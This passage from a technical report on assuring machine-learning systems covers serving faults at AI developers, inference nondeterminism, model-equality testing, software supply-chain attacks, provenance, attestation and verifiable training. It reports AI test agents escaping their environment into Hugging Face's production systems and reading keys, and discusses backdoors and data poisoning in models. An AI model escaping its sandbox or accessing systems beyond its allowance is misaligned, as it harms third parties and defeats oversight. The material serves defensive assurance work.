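The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, the router sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8% at first, to servers configured for conversations of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load sent many more short conversations to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The router tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got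 poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud were much less affected. At the peak, Amazon's service misrouted 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. As a result, a speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

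The hardest fault to find was a miscompilation by XLA, the ML compiler for TPUs. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler could run some operations in 32 bits to save time, so operations that should have identified the same top token sometimes did not. As a simplified example, suppose one operation finds that the highest probability is 0.501, and another keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least that high. The 16-bit format has no number between 0.5 and about 0.504, so it stores the top token's probability as 0.5, and the second operation drops the token. The engineers added a workaround.

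On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), they deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the servers used an approximate version of top-k, which should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

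Anthropic confirmed this bug for Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 too. It did not publish what share of requests the miscompilation or the corrupted output affected.

### Why the tests missed them, and the repairs

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests. Engineers also tried the model by hand, and each change went first to a small "canary" group. These checks did not expose the faults in time. According to Anthropic, its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so such mistakes barely change its benchmark scores. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The symptoms and their frequency also differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

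Engineers reversed the TPU misconfiguration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. The routing correction reached all of Google's cloud on 16 September and all of Amazon's on 18 September. Engineers rolled back the new sampling code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after user reports suggested that it was affected too. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. They have since replaced approximate top-k with the exact version, which had become much faster, and moved more operations to 32 bits. New releases must now also pass a test for unexpected characters.

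Public notices made the incident seem milder while it lasted. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a notice that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected for almost a month. Opus 4 and 4.1 had been affected for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not add Opus 3 until 12 September, and the 16% figure appeared five days later. A customer who has to judge the effect on a safety case needs such figures much sooner.

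The postmortem deals with the quality of answers. Anthropic did not report whether any of the faults changed how often Claude refused harmful requests.

### Later incidents

Other developers have since reported similar faults. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding assistant, Codex. The team found no single large cause. When it ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware, some older machines gave slightly worse results, and it removed them. It also found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the next token to those that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those from training, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

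The Codex team also compared the raw tokens that reached the engine across several months of software versions. It found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools and concluded that they were harmless. This is one of the easiest checks to run, because it only tests whether the tokens match exactly.

A product can fail even when the weights and the inference engine are sound. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed a new round of complaints on three changes to the software around the model:

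- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The code should have done this once but did it on every later turn, so the assistant lost track of why it had made its earlier changes. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

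The bug in the code that clears old reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. For an assurance case, the system prompt and the code that manages the conversation therefore need the same change control as the engine.

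OpenAI had two further incidents in 2026. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes the Codex lead's announcement in May that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5, though he gave no details of either. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports the Codex lead's 12 September update on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI removed some misconfigured engines that had measurably degraded the traffic running through them. An optional experiment in managing conversation history, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could also make the model stop early or answer old messages.

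The Chinese developer Zhipu AI also had trouble when its servers were busy. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of its GLM-5 models saw garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. Tests on a quiet server could easily miss a fault that appears only under load.

Some changes are deliberate. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026) describes restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5 at its launch to keep competitors from using Claude to build rival models. The restrictions could alter answers to certain questions about language-model research without notice to the user. Anthropic withdrew them after two days, on 10 June, and admitted that hiding them had been wrong. A customer whose safety case depends on a hosted model should therefore require the supplier to give notice of changes,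 including intentional ones.

A test score, including one from a safety evaluation, describes the model together with the software that ran it. Willison notes that Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's default software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

### Different answers at temperature zero

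The same prompt can get different answers even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, and got 80 different answers.

Thinking Machines concluded, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that inference is nondeterministic mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size. This happens on CPUs and TPUs as well as GPUs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, which changes the rounding. A common explanation was that parallel chips finish their additions in varying order, but Thinking Machines found that a language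 model's calculations rarely involve the kind of addition for which this matters.

Rounding rarely changes any given choice of token, but a long answer contains many choices, and some are nearly ties. If 1 choice in 1,000 is close enough to flip, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such choice. After a flip, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can be very different.

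Thinking Machines rewrote the low-level routines so that they split the sums the same way for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In one speed test, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS has since built on this work in SGLang, another inference engine. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that such routines need a new implementation for each operation and slow down even requests that don't need repeatable answers. Running every request alone would avoid the rewriting, but it would severely reduce the number of requests a server can handle. *LLM-42* instead generates text with the ordinary fast routines and then verifies it.

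Repeatable answers can still be wrong, but they make faults much easier to find. If the engine should give identical answers at every batch size, a single difference is enough reason to investigate, and nobody has to set a tolerance.

### The same open model from different providers

Many companies host the same open models, and customers usually can't see how. A provider may quantize a model to save money, fine-tune it or add a watermark without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer can detect such changes from the model's answers alone.

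The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution. The test uses a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the provider, E stands for the average, and k measures how similar two texts are. In the simplest case, k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time and the provider's version does so 60% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy then agree with probability 0.68, two from the provider with 0.52, and one from each with 0.56, so

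MMD² = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08

Identical distributions would give 0, but small samples never give exactly 0, so the customer needs to know how large a value chance alone could produce. One way is to shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the value each time.

With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the version of the test that Gao and colleagues recommend detected a typical change about three times in four (a median power of 77.4% across a range of changes). In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave a different distribution of outputs from Meta's published weights. If the test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain one or two of these. The result is two years old and doesn't show that the differences did any harm, but it does mean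 that a customer can't assume that safety results for published weights apply to a hosted copy.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It combined fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its typical answers, with the test of Gao and colleagues. It covered three services and eight model configurations on four benchmarks, two of them about harmful requests. Answers from one service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both differed significantly from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions.

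According to the same study, passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass covers only the prompts tested. A provider could also serve the right model during the test and a cheaper one afterwards. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running, addresses that problem more directly.

### A procedure for the production system

Whoever operates the servers can check much more than a customer can:

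1. Record the serving set-up: the weights, the inference engine and its settings, the compiler, the chip types, the chat template, the system prompt, the sampling settings and any filters. Check each server against this record.
2. Compare the tokens that reach the network with those that the official template produces. Include long conversations, sessions that resume after a pause, and requests that use tools.
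3. Compare output probabilities with a reference implementation. Feed both systems the same fixed text, so that one flipped token doesn't change everything after it. Repeat this on every chip type and at the batch sizes that occur in use. Compare the probabilities both before and after top-k and top-p, because Anthropic's miscompilation struck at that step.
4. Run the safety evaluations through the same entry point that users have, with the production prompt, filters and sampling settings and under realistic load. Report the results for each type of server separately.
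5. Send a new version to a small share of users first, and wait long enough for slow faults to appear. Anthropic's fault in the handling of old reasoning needed an hour's idleness.
6. Keep running the tests after release, and record which server produced each answer, so that engineers can trace a complaint to a machine.
7. Keep the previous version ready to run, together with its test results. Rehearse the switch on every platform, since Anthropic needed two weeks to get its routing fix everywhere.

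| Fault | Published extent | Check that would probably expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error (Anthropic, 2025) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | The same tests on each type of server |
| Corrupted output (Anthropic, 2025) | None | Probabilities against the reference; a search for unexpected characters |
| Top-k miscompilation (Anthropic, 2025) | None | Selected tokens against exact top-k at each batch size |
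| Constrained sampling (Codex, 2025) | Under 0.25% of sessions | Probabilities against the reference with the format rules switched on |
| Lost reasoning (Claude Code, 2026) | None | Raw tokens after an idle session against the expected history |
| Misconfigured engines (Astra, 2026) | None | Each engine's settings against the record |

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly and a new serving version might have reduced this to 88%. A team wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The number of questions for each version is

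n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.88,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

Many benchmarks are far smaller. With HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 problems, a team could reliably detect only a fall from 90% to about 79% or lower. The number of questions needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks, so detecting a fall to 89% takes about 14,700.

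This explains why the benchmarks were so unlikely to detect Anthropic's routing error. Suppose misrouted requests got 50% of questions right instead of 90% (Anthropic has published no such figure). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average would fall by only 0.32 points, and a test through the real router would need about 140,000 questions per version to detect the drop. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would need about 440. A test that compared the wrongly chosen servers directly with the normal ones would need about 20.

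A team can also use fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones. If 5% of the answers change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, about 1,600 questions are enough, because the unchanged answers add no noise. This advantage disappears if the two versions' answers vary independently, as they may at a high temperature.

Continuous testing requires even more questions. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and engineers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A 0.1% rate would reduce this to about one false alarm every three years, but each test would need about 8,300 questions per version.

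### Rare safety failures

By the same formula, changes in the rate of rare failures take very many attempts to detect. If a model complies with one kind of harmful request once in 10,000 attempts and a serving fault doubles this rate, a team would need about 235,000 attempts per version to notice. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts, even if the model never complies. Releasing to a small share of users first doesn't solve this, because someone would still have to recognise the few bad answers among many good ones.

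Teams can get more information from each request by comparing the two systems' output probabilities instead of only sampled answers. Suppose the reference implementation starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99.9% of the time, and the production system does so 99.8% of the time. The chance of not starting with a refusal has doubled, but a test that only sampled answers would need about 23,500 attempts from each system to detect the change. Comparing the probabilities directly would detect it with one request to each system, provided that ordinary rounding differences are smaller than 0.1 percentage points. The beginning of an answer is only a rough guide to the rest, but a change of this size on many harmful requests would be a good reason to stop a release.

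Another option is to test the model on inputs that often make it fail. If a set of jailbreaks succeeds 10% of the time, about 3,800 attempts per version are enough to detect a rise to 12%, as with the benchmark. The jailbreaks have to be varied, since a serving fault may weaken the model's refusals only in one language or in long conversations.

Neither method measures how often the served model will fail in real use. A developer who claims a very low failure rate has to rely on earlier tests of the model and show that the production system closely reproduces the tested model's behaviour.

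### Fixed inputs and fixed timing

The runway detector avoids most of these problems because it runs on one type of chip, with a constant batch size, no other users and no random draw. If engineers also fix the order of the additions, the same image should produce the same output bits every time. They can run the 3,488 held-back images on the onboard computer, store the outputs and require every later build and every unit to match them exactly. A single mismatch reveals a change, so they don't need to calculate a sample size. The computer can also run a few of the images as a self-test each time it starts.

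The detector must meet its deadline on every image, and a good average running time is weak evidence that it will. If it has 100 milliseconds per image, like the sign reader, it could average 60 and still take 130 on one image. The team should measure timing with all the other onboard software at its heaviest load, because tasks can interfere with one another, as EASA warned.

Measurements alone can't rule out late images, either. A one-hour test at ten images a second covers 36,000 images. If none is late, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 12,000 will be, assuming that delays are independent. A one-minute approach has 600 images, so up to 1 approach in 20 could still include a late one. The team therefore has to make a single late image harmless, for example by discarding it and carrying the aircraft's last position forward, and then analyse how many could be late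 in a row.

An aircraft also can't roll back to an earlier version in mid-flight. Instead, it enters a safe state in which the software marks the detector's output as invalid and the pilot or another navigation system takes over.

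## Protecting the pipeline against tampering and proving a model's origin

Tests can find an accidental fault because nobody has hidden it from them. Suppose a converter bug makes the runway detector answer wrongly on 1% of images. The chance that it affects none of the 3,488 held-back images is 0.99³⁴⁸⁸, far less than one in a trillion. An attacker who can alter the converter would instead make the fault appear only on images with a pattern that ordinary images don't contain. If the pattern sets 32 bits of the image to particular values, a random image matches it about once in 4 billion, and the detector passes the test with its usual score.

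Chen and colleagues built hidden responses that activate only when the model is compiled, and four detectors missed them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can alter a model so that no feasible amount of querying finds even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. An assurance case therefore also needs provenance, a verifiable record of who made the model, what they made it from and which tools they used.

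### Compromised packages

In an early case, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux over five days in December 2022 received a malicious package in place of a genuine dependency. According to PyTorch, the package could upload system details and files from the user's home directory, including login keys. The stable releases were unaffected. The PyTorch team withdrew the affected nightly packages, renamed the dependency and asked PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for control of the old name.

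On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a model-serving library that gives programs one interface to many companies' models. The releases stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces them to a compromised security scanner that ran in the same environment as LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The company behind LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its source, so a customer who reviewed that branch would not have found the attack.

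Aviation's scheme would put such a scanner under criterion 3, the lightest, but its criteria assume that faults are accidental. An attacker who compromises a scanner that can read the publishing credentials could use them to insert code, so the scanner's access matters as much as its function.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and, on 30 March, published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline. Attackers got in again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen access tokens to push and approve malicious packages on PyPI and Docker, a registry of ready-made software images.

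OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces an advisory on PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising PyTorch training code. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. The advisory, dated 30 April, told users to assume that their machines were compromised, replace every exposed credential, rebuild from a clean state and return to version 2.6.1. The cause was still under investigation at the last update, on 12 May.

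On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. The framework kept working normally, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), so functional tests would have passed. PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and the second after about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the average rate of 287 an hour. That matches the first version alone. At the same rate, the two versions together would have had about 190 downloads.

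The malicious code also tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud providers, but nobody has confirmed that it succeeded. Changing stored passwords does not cancel these tokens, so the security firm StepSecurity advised teams to review which identities their build systems can use.

The code in these packages targeted credentials rather than weights, but this is still serious for an assurance case because the credentials may give access to the storage that holds the checkpoints. If the runway team had trained on a machine with Lightning 2.6.2, it could not show that nobody had altered the weights after training unless it had kept a copy or a fingerprint of them somewhere the stolen credentials didn't reach.

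### Malicious files on model hubs

Developers often start from a model that somebody else uploaded to a hub such as Hugging Face. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models there with malicious code in their weights files. Hugging Face removed them within a day. Some older file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. The usual remedy is a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of them.

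A safe weights format doesn't protect a user who runs a program that comes with the model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) reported an imitation of an OpenAI release that copied the original's description almost word for word. Its loading script installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though HiddenLayer thought the count was probably inflated.

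### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's own production systems, where they stayed for about two and a half days. They were looking for solutions to the test, which OpenAI apparently built to measure skill.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was published on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were involved. It reports that the company had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted demonstration programs), it reports only that the company had found no evidence of tampering, and it makes no such statement about private models.

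Hugging Face followed with a 23-page report on 27 July, which Forlini (2026) contrasts with OpenAI's shorter account in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit, container image or package that had shipped. But the agents had obtained write permissions, reached a few source-code repositories and read a secret object containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of keys and credentials.

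Nobody has reported an altered model, and I see no reason to suspect one, but 

the finding rests on the company's own logs and examination. A user who had recorded a model's fingerprint before 11 July, when the agents reached the production systems, can check that one model without relying on Hugging Face at all.

The company fixed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and advised users to replace their access tokens.

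### Pinned and mirrored dependencies

The controls are easiest to judge by tracing how one file is made. Suppose an engineer commits the runway detector's training code, and a build system packages it with PyTorch and other libraries. A cluster then trains the network and saves a checkpoint whose hash begins 3fa9. A converter turns the checkpoint into a file whose hash begins 7c1e, and the aircraft's computer loads that file.

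Before any of this, the team pins each library to a hash. A version label is weaker because on some registries a publisher, or a thief with the publisher's password, can point it at a different file. The team also installs from a mirror, an internal store of approved copies. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes the company's notice, which says the official LiteLLM image was not affected by the March attack because its dependencies were pinned.

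Dholakia and Jaff also plan a waiting period before adopting new versions. Waiting a week would have avoided the malicious PyTorch, LiteLLM (March) and Agent Framework packages, which were available for five days at most. However, waiting delays security fixes, and it works only if somebody else installs the new version and notices the problem.

A verifier can check the pins to confirm that the build used exactly the listed files, but this does not prove that the files were harmless when the team approved them.

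### Isolated and reproducible builds

In an isolated build, each job runs in a fresh environment without access to other jobs' credentials. LiteLLM split its pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing to isolate them in this way. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that teams should delete build environments after each job, let credentials expire within an hour and block outgoing connections to unapproved addresses. These measures would limit what a malicious package could steal and where it could send it.

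A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same inputs gets the same bits. An independent engineer can therefore convert checkpoint 3fa9 on another machine and compare hashes. If the result is also 7c1e, an attacker would have had to tamper with both machines, or with something they share, to alter the output. Determinism is only weak evidence that the converter is correct.

Two engineers who use the same compromised converter will get the same bad file. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, described a similar attack in a 1984 lecture, in which a compromised compiler could insert a hidden flaw into programs whose source code looks clean.

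### Signed provenance

Someone who receives file 7c1e still can't tell which commit it came from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how trustworthy the record of a build is:

| Build level | What the producer must do | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply a record of how the file was built | Mistakes |
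| 2 | Build on a hosted platform that signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Use a platform that isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

For the runway detector, the team would want one record linking the commit and the dataset to 3fa9, and another linking 3fa9 to 7c1e. At level 3, a team member could not forge either record from inside the training job.

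A customer who required provenance from LiteLLM's own build platform would probably have rejected the March releases, because they were not built from any commit on the main branch. The October attack would have been harder to catch this way. If stolen tokens let the attackers approve a change and send it through the normal pipeline, the platform would have signed accurate provenance for a malicious build.

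Ultralytics, a popular library for object detectors, had already suffered a similar attack in December 2024. PyPI's analysis found that the first malicious releases came from the project's genuine build process, while the attacker uploaded later ones with a leftover password. Signed records helped investigators tell the two groups apart but did not stop the first releases.

A provenance record also cannot show whether the training data is safe, because a dataset poisoned before it was hashed will still match its recorded hash. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, though the trigger only made the models produce gibberish.

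### Signing the model

A model signature covers a list of the hashes of all the model's files. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. Developers can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an account and records the signature in a public log. LiteLLM plans to sign its releases with Sigstore's tool Cosign so users can detect packages published with stolen credentials.

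Signatures would have made the Hugging Face break-in easier to assess. An intruder who can write to the hub can replace a model and the hash displayed beside it, but can't produce the author's signature if the author keeps the key elsewhere. Signatures would also have helped against the fake OpenAI repository if users had known which identity to expect and checked for it.

The aircraft's computer can check the signature on 7c1e each time it starts, which confirms that the file has not changed since the team signed it. This check doesn't show that the file was sound at signing, and the signature on checkpoint 3fa9 can't show that either, because conversion changes the file. An attacker could also install an older detector with a valid signature and a known defect, so the computer must check the version too. Checking the signature at loading doesn't detect later changes in memory, such as deliberately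 flipped bits.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software, added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. The runway detector's list would include the datasets, the network's structure, the PyTorch release, the converter and any pre-trained model, with their hashes.

A bill of materials is mainly useful after an incident. On 30 April 2026, a company with 40 models and a complete bill of materials for each could have searched for PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and found the affected models in minutes. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, recommends a standard bill of materials for AI that the US military buys, and lists the lack of one among the gaps that the 2026 defence act leaves open.

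The list is the supplier's own declaration of what it used. A verifier can check some entries against signed provenance, but cannot tell from the list alone whether the supplier left out a dataset.

### Confidential computing and attestation

These records describe files, but a customer of a hosted model also wants to know what is running on the server. In confidential computing, the chip encrypts a program's memory and prevents the server's operator from accessing it. At startup, the hardware hashes the software it loads. When a customer sends a fresh random number, the chip returns an attestation containing the number and the hash, signed with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old attestation.

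Suppose the inference software loads only the weights file 7c1e. A customer who has inspected that software and receives an attestation with its hash learns that a genuine chip is running the software, and therefore the model in that file. The chip's arithmetic can still be wrong, since a defective chip can sign a valid attestation.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an overhead of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests and almost none for large models with long texts, because most of the overhead comes from moving encrypted data to and from the GPU.

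Attestation is weakest against attackers with physical access to the servers. In 2025, *TEE.fail* extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000 and used them to forge attestations. Attestation therefore protects well against a remote intruder or a careless employee, and less well against a provider that owns the servers and wants to cheat.

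### Showing that a model came from a stated training run

A regulator that does not want to rely on the developer's build platform or a chip maker's keys can instead replay parts of the training run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the developer saves checkpoints and the order of the data during training. The verifier repeats some of the segments between checkpoints and accepts the run if the results are close enough to the saved ones.

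Different chips round differently, so a verifier checking a training history has to accept results that are only close to the recorded ones. Later researchers showed that a cheat can use this allowance to construct a false history with less work than real training.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets a verifier repeat training exactly on a different type of GPU, so the check needs no allowance for differences between chips. The developer calculates in 64 bits and rounds to 32 after each operation, which usually removes those differences. They can remain when a value is near a rounding boundary. If the format kept one decimal, 2.3499 on one chip would become 2.3 and 2.3501 on another would become 2.4. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the verifier rounds them the same way. The method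 reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for networks of up to 117 million weights (GPT-2).

If a run can be replayed exactly, a verifier who repeats all of it can compare hashes of the two histories to find the first step where they differ. A binary search over a million steps takes about 20 comparisons.

Repeating only a sample of the training segments takes less computation. A verifier who repeats 300 of 10,000 segments at random uses 3% of the original computation and has a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of them. If the developer falsified a single segment, the chance is only 3%. The verifier also has to check that the starting weights came from an agreed random seed, since a developer could otherwise begin with a model that already contains a backdoor.

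Replay requires the developer to hand over the data and the weights. A cryptographic proof of training can keep both secret, but it takes much more computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, Kaizen needed 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At that speed, a single pass through the runway detector's 28,442 training images would take about 18 days to prove.

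### Showing that an output came from a stated model

The checksum that catches faulty chips also illustrates how a proof of inference works. For A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], the true product is [19 22; 43 50], with row sums of 41 and 93. A dishonest provider could return [20 21; 43 50], which has the same row sums. To prevent this, the checker waits until the provider has committed to an answer and then picks a random multiplier for each column, say 3 and 5:

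- Short route: B times the multipliers gives 5 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 45 and 7 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 61, and the first row of A times those gives 1 × 45 + 2 × 61 = 167.
- The provider's first row: 20 × 3 + 21 × 5 = 165.

The forgery passes only if the two multipliers are equal, which practically never happens when the checker draws them from a huge range of numbers.

Cryptographic proof systems extend such random checks to a whole network. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match with different weights. It then proves that the output follows from the committed weights and the given input, without showing the weights to the checker. These systems work with whole numbers, so they prove the output of a quantized version of the network.

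*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved an inference of a model with 13 billion weights, one of the largest in the published work. Generating the proof took just under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A GPU can run a network of that size once in under a second, so proving an inference takes roughly a thousand times as long as running it. A later system, *zkGPT* (2025), proved an inference of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds.

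If the verifier is allowed to hold the weights, replay takes far less compute. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compressed record of the largest values inside the network, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating the text token by token, and checks that the values agree within rounding. Engines that produce identical bits at every batch size allow a stricter comparison, but they run slower, as Thinking Machines measured.

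| Method | Largest model in these works | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of training | 117 million weights | The repeated steps, 64-bit arithmetic and a rounding log |
| Cryptographic proof of training | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step of 16 images |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | 13 billion weights | Just under 15 minutes per proof |
| Replay of inference from a compressed record | 8 billion weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass through the model |

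For the runway detector, investigators can rerun a logged image on the certified software and compare the new output with the original bit for bit. Cryptographic proofs are worth the overhead mainly when a developer won't show its weights to the people who have to trust the answers. Even then, a proof shows only that an output came from the weights the developer committed to. The developer must also show that those weights are the ones that went through the safety tests, for example by having the evaluators sign the commitment together with their results.

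## Qualifying the tools or verifying their outputs: the arguments and the costs

No team has the resources for every check on every tool, so it has to decide which tools to trust, which outputs to check and which uses to give up. People who work on certification give four main answers.

Dmitriev and colleagues want developers to qualify the tools that manage the data and train the network, whereas Durand and colleagues leave the training tools untrusted and rely on tests of the finished network. ECSS (2023), which writes standards for European space projects, explains in a draft handbook how to apply a "safety cage architecture", which contains the model so that a wrong output does little harm. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA intends to refuse learned components at DAL A and B, at least at first.

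A team can combine these answers. Durand and colleagues, for example, also surround their runway detector with conventional checks.

### Where the regulators lean

Both aviation regulators lean towards checking the model, though for different reasons. EASA requires qualification of the training environment only if the applicant claims credit for it, and prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible. The FAA worries that the draft standard ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the product that flies. It has told the industry that it wants evidence on six points: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. An applicant could supply all of this evidence without examining the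 training framework's source code.

The FAA has agreed on how to approve one such function. Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network in place of a slow algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network, its data and its training tools and submitted test results. The FAA then approved an Issue Paper, a document that settles how to show compliance where existing guidance falls short. The function is at DAL D and the pilot can ignore its advice, so the case offers little guidance on approving a network that steers the aircraft.

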